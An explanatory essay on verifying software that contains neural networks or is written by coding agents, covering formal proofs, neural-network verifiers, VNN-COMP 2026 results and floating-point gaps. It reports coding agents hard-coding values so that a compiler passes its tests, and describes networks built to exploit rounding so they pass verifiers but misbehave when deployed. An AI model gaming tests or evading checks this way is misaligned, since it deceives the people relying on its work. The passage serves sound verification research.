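# Verifying software that contains learned components or is built by AI agents

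## What verification means when software learns or is written by an agent

Software verification means establishing that a program does what it should. Most engineers do this by testing, which means running the program on chosen inputs and checking the output. Since the 1960s a smaller community has also developed formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for stating what a program must do and proving that it does so. Some formally verified software is in everyday use. *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software* (Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of CompCert, a C compiler that Airbus uses for aircraft control systems and that has a machine-checked proof of correctness, and verified cryptographic code in Firefox, Chrome and Android. Such cases are rare because the proofs take so much work. CompCert took roughly 100,000 lines of proof for 42,000 lines of compiler.

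Two developments have complicated this practice. Many programs now contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as the neural network that detects pedestrians in a car's camera images. Coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run tools and act on the results over many steps, now write a large share of new code, and in some companies they also test and review it. The vocabulary for judging such software is older than both developments, and a very small program is enough to introduce it.

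### The maximum of a list

Take a function that receives a list of whole numbers and returns the largest. A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, against which someone can check it. "Return the largest number" is nearly one, but it leaves open what should happen with an empty list. For a list v with n entries and a result m, a formal version reads:

- precondition, which the caller must ensure: n ≥ 1
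- postcondition: m = v[j] for at least one position j
- postcondition: v[i] ≤ m for every position i

Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, includes this function among its examples, and Debian's *maximum.dfy* is a 32-line copy of it. Both postconditions are needed. If m did not have to occur in the list, a program could return the sum of the entries' absolute values, which is at least as large as any entry. If entries could exceed m, a program could simply return the first one. The file includes a lemma showing that only one number can satisfy both postconditions, because any two that did would each be at most the other and therefore equal.

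Specification fidelity is how well a formal specification captures what people wanted. It is rarely as high as it is here, but the comment at the top of the file has "preconditions" where its author clearly meant "postconditions". Verifiers don't check comments, so they won't detect this mistake.

A test runs the function on one input, say [3, 9, 4], and a test oracle decides whether the output is right. The oracle might be a person who wrote down 9 beforehand, a second program that sorts the list and takes the last entry, or the two postconditions evaluated on the result. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct and complete if it accepts everything correct. Suppose the only check is that shuffling the list leaves the answer unchanged. That oracle is complete, since a correct function always passes,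 but it is unsound because a function that returns the smallest entry also passes.

Suppose the programmer starts the running maximum at 0 instead of at the first entry. The function passes on [3, 9, 4] and on every other list that has at least one entry of zero or more. On [−5, −2] it returns 0 instead of −2. Testing every input is not feasible, because there are 2^320, or about 10^96, lists of ten 32-bit numbers alone.

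A proof covers all of them at once. The function walks along the list and keeps the largest entry so far, and the programmer supplies a loop invariant, a statement that must hold before every step. Here the invariant is that the running maximum occurs in the list and no entry already visited exceeds it. From the code and the specification, the verifier generates proof obligations, logical statements that it must prove before the code counts as verified. It must prove that the invariant holds at the start, that each step preserves it, and that it implies the postconditions once the walk has covered the whole list. With the faulty starting value of 0, the proof fails at the first of these, because 0 might not occur in the list.

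Formal verification is machine-checked reasoning that a program meets its specification for every input covered. Brun and colleagues stress that the result means "correct with respect to the specification", so a proof is less useful if the specification is wrong or incomplete.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of the kind it handles. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that always answers "unknown" is sound. Dafny is designed to be sound but not complete, so it rejects some correct programs until the programmer adds a hint such as an invariant. Any proof depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the proved property to hold when the program runs. For the maximum function, the trusted base includes the verifier, the automated solver it calls, the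 compiler that produces the machine code, and the processor.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Computability theory limits what verification can do in general. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no general method can decide, from a program's text, any property of its behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For example, suppose a tool could always correctly determine whether a program computes the maximum of a list. Take any program A and input x, and build a new program that runs A on x, discards the result, and then computes the maximum of a list. The new program computes the maximum if A stops on x, and otherwise never returns anything. The tool could therefore be used to decide whether any program stops on any input, and Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

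The theorem concerns a single method that handles every program and always answers correctly. Rice added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." The Dafny proof is one example. Other ways to make proof feasible are to let a tool answer "unknown" or to keep to a style of code for which proofs are easy. The theorem does not apply at all to some kinds of program. A simple feed-forward network performs a fixed number of arithmetic operations and stops, so questions about its outputs are decidable in principle, and the obstacle is computing time. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) likewise argues that the lack of a test for arbitrary AI systems does not prevent anyone from constructing a particular system together with a proof about it.

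A more intelligent verifier still faces this limit. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) describes a program that runs a given verifier on the program's own code and misbehaves exactly when the verdict is "has the property". A verifier that makes no mistakes can never return that verdict, so the program behaves well but the verifier cannot certify it. This matters little in engineering, because nobody needs that program and a customer can turn down software that comes without a proof.

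### Proofs from authors nobody trusts

A short program can check a proof, no matter who or what produced it, by confirming that each step follows from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. Checking therefore doesn't require the insight, luck or large amount of computing that finding a proof can take.

Necula and Lee (1996) turned this into a working system in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. An operating system published a safety policy, and anyone who wanted to run code inside its core had to attach a proof that the code obeyed the policy. The system checked the proof before running the code. For the network packet filters they wrote, this one-time check took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than those made safe by other means.

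In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created the programming language and proof checker Lean, argues that AI-written code needs the same arrangement. A small kernel of a few thousand lines would check every step, and the AI would stay entirely outside the trusted part. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones. For these it recommends comparing the proved theorem with a trusted copy of the statement, building the submission in a sandbox, and checking the proof with several independently written kernels.

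Even then, the sandbox has to hold, the kernels must not share a bug, and a person must have read the theorem correctly. *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a set of release notes in the Lean Language Reference, describes a flaw in Lean's kernel that Patrick Hulin found with the help of an AI model. The flaw let a malicious program running in the same process get any theorem accepted, including false ones, though it did not affect the recommended procedure. A proof removes the need to trust its author, but people still have to rely on the trusted base and keep repairing it.

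### Three cases

In the simplest case, ordinary code calls a learned component. An emergency braking system might consist of a few thousand lines of readable code that determine when to brake and a neural network that identifies what the camera sees. The network is a large array of numbers, with no line that states a rule about pedestrians. Usually there is no specification either, because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian. Developers instead use labelled images, which define the right answer only for those images. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues point out in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that accuracy on such data measures performance without guaranteeing anything. Neural network verifiers can prove narrower properties, but the benchmark networks in their annual competition have between a few hundred and a few million parameters, compared with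 hundreds of billions in large language models.

Code written by a coding agent is ordinary code with a defined meaning, so every classical method applies to it. The first difficulty is its volume. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, into Rust in 11 days. The change added over a million lines, at a peak rate of about 1,300 a minute. A careful reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would need more than three hours for one minute of peak output and over 2,500 hours for the whole change.

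Code changes submitted by agents often have no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) that agents had submitted to popular public projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and 84% had either none or only reviews by other agents. Some maintainers may have read the changes without leaving a comment. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of unreviewed agent changes was falling. Projects that merge unreviewed work did so for 69% of agents' changes to tests, but only 25% of their bug fixes. Maintainers seem to be prioritizing which changes to review, but tests are an odd choice to leave unreviewed because projects rely on them to check the rest of the code.

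A coding agent may also write code that passes the check without doing the job, because developers train agents partly by rewarding them when tests pass. An agent could satisfy the test above by returning 9 whenever the list is [3, 9, 4]. De Moura reports that a 100,000-line C compiler, which Anthropic's agents built in two weeks, contains hard-coded values that satisfy its test suite and will not generalise. De Moura concludes that proofs, unlike tests, cannot be gamed. This is true only if the agent does not control the specification, since an agent that writes its own can prove something vacuous.

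The hardest case is a development process in which agents write the code, test it and monitor it in operation, because verification must then judge the process rather than a program. Sumner's method already moves in this direction. When something went wrong, Sumner changed the instructions and loops that generated the code and left the code itself to the agents. Two more copies of the same model reviewed each piece of code, seeing only the change and not the first copy's reasoning. They caught memory errors that the compiler had missed. But copies of one model may well share blind spots, and a list of the bugs they caught doesn't show how many they missed.

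Companies also differ on how much authority they give review agents. According to *Who Approved This?* (2026), Anthropic's agents comment on nearly every internal change but do not approve any, while GitHub's agent can approve changes. A model update may also replace the agents that write, test and review code on the same day, so that earlier evidence about the process no longer describes it.

A single product can fit all three descriptions, for instance when agents write and maintain the braking code around a neural network. The cases still need separate treatment because a method that works for one can be useless for another.

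### The verified-AI agenda

Much of the research on the first case follows an agenda that Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry set out in 2016 and later revised as "Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence". They argue that formal verification needs three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. AI makes each hard to write down, and they identify two further challenges in the tools and the design process.

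Their first challenge is modelling the environment. If the model lets other cars do anything, an accident is always possible, and nearly all the verifier's alarms are false. They propose using probabilities where data supports them and leaving behaviour unconstrained elsewhere. They also want designers to extract the assumptions a guarantee depends on, so that the car can check them while driving.

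Engineers can specify that the whole car must keep a minimum distance from any object, which avoids having to define a pedestrian. They can then work out what the network must get right for the car to keep that distance.

The third challenge is modelling the learned system. The paper's braking example used colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels and networks of up to 60 million parameters. Some systems also keep changing after deployment. The paper suggests using simplified models and searching over meaningful features, such as the position and colour of a car, rather than individual pixels.

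The fourth challenge is computational engines. Verifiers must handle probabilities and degrees of success as well as yes-or-no answers. They must also split large systems into parts, which normally requires a specification for every part, but the perception network has none.

The last is correct-by-construction design, which uses training methods and architectures that build the property in from the start. Some environments will always fall outside any design-time guarantee, so the paper pairs this with protection at run time.

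The agenda applies better to some uses of agents than to others. Code written by an agent needs no special modelling, because its meaning is already defined. Specifying what the code should do is as hard as before, and harder when the agent drafts the specification. For a process run by agents, even the first of the three inputs, a model of the system, is missing, because the system changes with each new AI model.

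### Four kinds of assurance

Proof gives the strongest assurance and covers every input the specification allows. That assurance depends on an accurate specification, an accurate model of the world and a correct trusted base.

A statistical guarantee bounds the probability of failure with a stated confidence. If a program fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so 3,000 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. This bound applies to actual use only if the tests are drawn from the same conditions. For example, the faulty maximum function that starts from 0 fails on about one in a thousand lists of ten numbers drawn evenly from −100 to 100, but it fails on every list of ten losses that a bookkeeper enters as negative numbers.

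Run-time assurance leaves the component unverified and checks its output instead. For the maximum function, a few lines of trusted code can test the two postconditions after every call and switch to a slow, simple sorting routine if either fails. This approach requires an output that is easy to check and a safe fallback. A camera network has neither in any obvious form, because no short program can confirm that the road is empty, and braking hard on a motorway can itself be dangerous.

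Most software in use is supported only by empirical evidence, such as passed tests, reviews, years of operation and incident logs. This evidence is reliable only if the future resembles the past and somebody noticed the failures. OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had many users and reviewers, yet the Heartbleed bug, which exposed private data, went unnoticed in it for two years.

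## Proving properties of a neural network

A trained neural network is a fixed function f that turns one list of numbers into another. To verify it, someone chooses a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and a program tries to prove that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. The program returns "holds", returns "violated" with a counterexample (an input in X whose output falls outside Y), or stops without a result, usually because it ran out of time. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no such quick check for "holds".

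### Properties in use

Most research concerns local robustness. For an image x* that a network labels "cat", X contains every image close to x*, and Y contains every output that still means "cat". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines "close" as ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε. Under the most common measure of distance, no colour value may change by more than ε. An ε of 2/255 lets each value move by two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a change people can hardly see.

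Robustness is popular partly because it can be specified without formally defining what the network should recognise, such as a cat. But a proof of robustness only shows that the network gives an image and all its neighbours the same label, which may be wrong. Each proof also covers only one image and its neighbourhood, so proving robustness for ten thousand test images does not guarantee it for the next image from the camera.

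When a network has a few meaningful inputs, engineers can specify more useful properties. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and one version uses 45 small networks. Each network has five inputs that describe the two aircraft and five outputs that score the possible advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One property is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten such properties in 2017, and researchers now check 186 combinations of network and property. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the best tools settled all 186, and that the property holds in 139 and fails in 47. To find out whether one bad advisory leads to a collision, engineers have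 to analyze the whole system, because the outcome depends on how both aircraft then move.

A monotonicity property requires the output to move in a known direction when an input does. For example, some databases use a network to estimate how many records a query will return, and a broader query should never get a lower estimate. One benchmark in the 2026 competition contained 50 monotonicity properties of the ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found a counterexample to every one.

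Monotonicity is a property of two runs of the same network, and VNN-LIB, the field's standard language for specifying properties, could not express such properties until recently. A VNN-LIB query lists the constraints on inputs and outputs that a counterexample would meet, and a verifier proves the property by showing that nothing satisfies them all. Version 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output, so people merged two copies of a network into one file and verified that file, although it was not what they would deploy. Designers of a power-grid benchmark likewise had to build sines and cosines into the network because the language lacked them.

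*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists further gaps in the old version. It had no official grammar, so tools accepted incompatible variants. It also had no number types and no mathematical definition of what a query means. In the new version, a query can declare several networks and state that two of them are identical or share a structure, which allows a network to be compared with its retrained copy. A query can also constrain values inside a hidden layer, and so express a property of an intermediate representation.

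Roy and colleagues also gave VNN-LIB a formal semantics and checked the standard's consistency in Agda, a proof assistant. Their main obstacle was that ONNX, the file format that stores the networks, has no formal semantics. They therefore defined VNN-LIB relative to an abstract interface that must be implemented for each version of ONNX. As a result, a query's meaning is only as exact as the specification of what the network file computes.

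### A network with two neurons

ReLU, the most common nonlinear step in these networks, replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and the network

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The task is to prove y ≤ 2.5. Call the two sums z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂.

The method that needs the least computation propagates intervals through the network. Both z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU output lies between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This bound is correct but too loose to show whether y can exceed 2.5. It is loose because the method ignores how z₁ and z₂ are related. They can't both reach 2 for the same input, since z₁ does so only when x₂ = 1 and z₂ only when x₂ = −1.

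Keeping the bounds as formulas in the inputs preserves some of that connection. Between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU lies on or below the straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, and the bound falls from 4 to 3. This is the idea behind CROWN, a family of bound-propagation methods. The algorithm works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with a line above its graph if the neuron raises the output, or a line below if the neuron lowers it. It stops when only inputs remain, leaving a linear formula whose maximum over a box is easy to find. Many lines fit below the graph, and a refinement called α-CROWN adjusts their slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound. The computation is all matrix arithmetic, so it runs fast on graphics processors.

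A bound of 3 still does not prove y ≤ 2.5. The error comes from replacing each ReLU's bend with a line. Each ReLU is linear once the sign of its input z is known, so the verifier splits the problem by the sign of z₁.

- If z₁ ≤ 0, the first ReLU is 0 and y = ReLU(z₂) ≤ 2. This half is finished.
- If z₁ ≥ 0, the first ReLU equals z₁, and y ≤ x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2, which can still reach 3. The verifier splits this half again by the sign of z₂.
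  - If z₂ ≥ 0, then y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ ≤ 2.
  - If z₂ ≤ 0, then y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.

The property holds, and the true maximum is 2, which the network reaches at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. If the claim had been y ≤ 1.5, that point would have been a counterexample. This procedure, called branch and bound, needed three cases rather than four because the bound was tight enough to prove one half without splitting it again. On large networks, such savings determine whether the verifier finishes. The box around the inputs was enough to prove each case in this example. In harder ones, the verifier must also use the constraint that the inputs lie on one side of a split, which β-CROWN builds into the bound propagation.

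Older complete methods use a general solver. Mixed-integer programming gives each neuron a variable a that is either 0 or 1. For either neuron here, the output r must satisfy r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ 2a and r ≤ z + 2(1 − a). Setting a = 0 forces r = 0, and setting a = 1 forces r = z. If the solver relaxes the problem by letting a take any value from 0 to 1, adding the last two constraints gives r ≤ (z + 2)/2, the same line as before. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) traces how branch and bound, using relaxations that take little compute, largely replaced direct use of such solvers.

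### Why the problem is hard in general

A proof may have to consider up to 2ⁿ cases for a network with n ReLU neurons whose inputs can be either positive or negative. For one ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons, that is about 10⁹⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a property is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check, but finding one, or showing that none exists, is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. All known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

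The proof turns 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a network. In 3-SAT, one must decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a formula, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c". If true is 1 and false is 0, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this clause is false and 0 otherwise, so the sum of one such neuron per clause is the number of false clauses. A verifier treats inputs as continuous, so the network must also detect values such as 0.5. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) does this, since it is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes the total of all these terms zero. Any program that could always decide quickly whether the total stays positive would solve 3-SAT quickly too.

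Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built a benchmark on the same principle, with 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable formulas of up to 100 variables. Four tools in the 2026 competition got all 100 right. They could do so because typical instances can be much easier than the worst case. In many practical problems, most neurons keep one sign throughout X, so the verifier never has to split them. The first ACAS Xu proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds each. But the difficulty depends on how the network is written as well as on what it computes. ReluSplitter makes a property harder to prove by rewriting the network to compute the same function with more neurons of uncertain sign.

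### VNN-COMP 2026

The annual competition provides the best public record of what verifiers can do. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and no answer scores zero. Instances are grouped into benchmarks, each of which contributes up to 100 points to the total, however many instances it has. The time limits in a benchmark usually add up to six hours at most. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost.

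Thirteen tools entered the main track of 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances, compared with seven tools in the ranking a year earlier.

| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
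| Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, combines the methods of the worked example and also won in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, record. Its team also proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, alone or with others. Participants can tune their tools to the benchmarks in advance, so the scores probably flatter the tools compared with what a newcomer would get. König and colleagues ran verifiers on 79 networks from a practitioner's point of view and found that no tool was best everywhere. SuperSimple, which its author wrote as a deliberately minimal baseline, still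 solved 46% of the instances, so a good part of the competition is now easy.

The column of incorrect results also counts missing or invalid counterexamples, so an error there doesn't always mean that a tool proved a false property. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug that garbled the tool's counterexamples. NeuralSAT made 86 of its 94 errors on safeNLP, a benchmark of small sentence classifiers. It solved 963 instances there, worth 9,630 points, but lost 12,900 in penalties, so it scored zero for the benchmark.

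A few benchmarks show what makes a network hard to verify.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 158 |
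| Tiny ImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 | 178 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 16 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 111 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, is by far the largest, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of those properties let only a single pixel change, which leaves most neurons with a fixed sign. The vision transformers have about two thousand times fewer parameters, yet the two leading tools failed on more than a third of the instances.

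ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported that all 200 properties of those transformers hold, whereas α,β-CROWN proved only 123. ACT may have a better method for this architecture, or it may have a bug. The scoring doesn't distinguish between the two, because an answer of "holds" is accepted unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had removed the instances for which they could find one. They warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. Because scores are relative to the best tool, ACT received full marks and α,β-CROWN got 61.5.

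### Vibecheck, a verifier written by a coding agent

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created the runner-up, vibecheck, over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly running the model Opus 4.8. They describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that they instructed an agent rather than writing the code themselves. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, slope optimisation in the style of α-CROWN, integer programming and a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its creators think may be new. It came second in both tracks, within 3% of the winner's score in the main one, and gave no incorrect results. The same laboratory's older verifier, nnenum, finished eleventh with a score of 58. Bak is also one of the competition's organisers, though every tool ran in the same way on the organisers' machines.

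An agent wrote part of the trusted base here, so trust in the verdicts must rest on something other than confidence in the author.

For 1,161 of the 3,108 instances it solved, vibecheck returned counterexamples. The organisers ran the networks on them, so these answers don't have to be taken on trust. For the other 1,947 instances, vibecheck answered "holds", and the evidence for those answers is indirect.

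Only a counterexample can expose a wrong "holds" verdict. The main track contained more than 1,100 instances with known counterexamples, and vibecheck got none of them wrong. If these instances were a random sample of actual use, the 3/n rule for tests without a failure would put its error rate on false properties below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But they came from public benchmarks that the developers, and presumably the agent, could test against for weeks. An agent that keeps fixing its code until it passes the benchmark can easily leave bugs in cases the benchmark does not cover.

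SoundnessBench is a better test, because its designers hid counterexamples where standard searches tend to miss them. Vibecheck found 39 of these, left seven instances unsolved and made no false claim. α,β-CROWN found 45 but received its only penalty there, and NeuralSAT received eight penalties. This is good evidence that vibecheck does not treat a failed search for counterexamples as proof, but it comes from only 60 instances on two simple networks. Human-written verifiers with years of development have no stronger guarantee. The competition seems right to treat both kinds of tool alike, but this means that neither has to justify a "holds" verdict with anything an outsider can check.

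### Verifiers that produce proofs

The verifier can avoid this problem by attaching a proof to each "holds" verdict for a simpler program to check, as in Necula and Lee's scheme for untrusted code.

This format suits ReLU networks well. In the worked example, a counterexample to y ≤ 2.5 would have to lie in one of the three cases. When z₁ and z₂ are both at least zero, y = 2x₁, so a counterexample needs 2x₁ > 2.5. But the input range gives x₁ ≤ 1, so 2x₁ ≤ 2, which is a contradiction. The certificate for this case is the instruction "take the limit on x₁ twice". Farkas' lemma guarantees that such an instruction exists whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. A full proof consists of the tree of splits and one instruction for each final case. The checker confirms that the splits cover every possibility and does the additions, which it can carry out in exact fractions.

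Desmartin, Isac and colleagues developed such a checker in the theorem prover Imandra for proofs from Marabou, an established verifier. They see it as a way for proof assistants to use neural network verifiers, as they already use other automatic solvers. NeuralSAT's developers have also published a method for generating and checking proofs. If vibecheck produced proofs like these, users could check its results, so it would matter little who wrote the tool.

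The competition does not require proofs. Ladner and colleagues call requiring them for "holds" verdicts a longer-term goal. One likely reason for the delay is that a certificate grows with the number of cases, and a hard instance can have very many. The fastest tools also compute with rounded numbers on graphics processors, so they would have to recover exact proofs from approximate calculations.

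### The network that actually runs

Even a perfect proof of this kind concerns a function on real numbers, while the deployed network uses floating-point numbers. These have limited precision, and rounding makes the result depend on the order of operations. Szász and colleagues give two examples. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1, while double precision gives the correct answer of 1. With 2⁵³ in place of 2²⁴, double precision also gives 0 if it adds from left to right, but gives 1 if the subtraction comes first. Graphics processors split long sums across many parallel units, and the order of addition can change from one run to the next.

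An attacker can exploit differences in rounding between the verifier and the deployed hardware. A few neurons compute a sum that rounds differently on the two and use the result as a switch, so the network behaves well in the verifier but badly on the customer's hardware. Szász and colleagues built such networks, and every verifier they tested accepted properties that the deployed network violated. They also proved that the usual interval methods, which do account for rounding, correctly bound the real-valued result but may not bound the deployed result unless the order of operations is known. Running the verifier at higher precision does not help, because it brings the verifier closer to exact arithmetic rather than to the arithmetic of the deployed hardware.

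For a network from an honest developer, the danger is much smaller. In the worked example, the true maximum is 2 and the limit is 2.5, and rounding errors of about one part in ten million cannot close that gap. Rounding becomes a problem when the margin is tiny, the network is deep enough for errors to build up, or the network's origin is unknown, as it is for anyone who downloads a model.

The competition has had the same problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke a constraint by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the constraints exactly, and they ran each network in one fixed software version. If the network's output missed the required violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but its counterexample could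 not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that the outcome in borderline cases still depends on their choice of software.

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call the mismatch the implementation gap, and researchers are trying to close it in several ways. VNN-LIB 2.0 makes the gap visible by requiring each query to name the number type the network uses or use the type "real", which explicitly permits the verifier to ignore rounding. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, study general software verifiers that analyse the network's code, including its floating-point operations. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the gap for certificates that bound how fast a network's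 output can change as its input changes. Networks that use fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have a known maximum size, may be the simplest option where a proof really matters.

### Training a network so that it can be verified

Ordinary training produces networks that are hard to verify and often not robust. At each step, certified training computes bounds on the network's output over the whole neighbourhood of a training image, and penalises the network if the worst output within those bounds would be wrong. Even crude methods then give fairly tight bounds on the trained network's output, but the network is less accurate.

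Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers this way for a benchmark in the 2026 competition. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness.

| Data and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
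| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and good classifiers without such training label well over 95% of them correctly. At an ε of 2/255, the normal network is therefore more than ten percentage points less accurate, in exchange for a proof for about two thirds of the images. At 8/255, a change still small to the eye, there is a proof for only about a third.

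The timeouts in the last column could change which network ranks higher. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each image and ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000. At 2/255 the wide network looks less robust than the normal one, with 60% against 66%. But if every image that timed out were robust, the figures would be 74.6% and 72.6%, so these results don't show which network is more robust. Kaulen concludes that verification time is becoming a major bottleneck for further progress, since an improvement in training has limited value if it takes too long to confirm. The competition used 60 of the images, with an emphasis on hard ones, and the winner solved 38.

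### The distance to large language models

The vision transformers in the competition use the same basic architecture as language models. They have two or three layers, three attention heads and fewer than 80,000 parameters, while a large language model has over a million times as many parameters. Their designers also had to simplify one of the standard components. They label about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The winning tool proved 123 of 200 properties, with a limit of 100 seconds per image, when each colour value could change by one step in 255.

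Attention is harder to bound than ReLU because it multiplies values that both depend on the input, and no simple pair of lines encloses the product of two uncertain quantities. Loose bounds in one layer make the next layer's bounds looser, and large models have dozens of layers. A language model also feeds each word it produces back in as input, so a property of a whole answer involves hundreds of runs in sequence. Work on larger models has started. In September 2026, Duong, Le and Nguyen, who develop NeuralSAT, published ZonoGPT, a proposal for bounding the behaviour of GPT-type models.

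Even a much faster verifier would need a defined set of inputs, X, and a defined set of outputs, Y, which are hard to specify for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 pieces, and no definition of a small change groups together the prompts that mean the same thing. To specify Y, somebody would have to define harmful or false answers as a set of numbers. Local robustness, which requires that small changes to an input leave the answer unchanged, avoids this difficulty for images. It is much less useful for text, where adding "not" to a sentence should change the answer.

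The safeNLP benchmark shows what researchers can prove about language today. One of its tasks is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer truthfully. A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each question into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30, and a classifier with 4,000 parameters labels the result. The designers generated paraphrases of each question, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and required the classifier to recognise every point in the box. The benchmark also includes medical questions and has 1,080 boxes in total. For every box, the two leading tools either proved that the classifier met the requirement or found a counterexample, and 662 boxes contained one. Some of those counterexamples may be points that no actual sentence produces. A user may also phrase a question in a way that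 falls outside every box, and Sentence-BERT, which determines where each sentence falls, remains unverified.

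## What testing and sampling can guarantee

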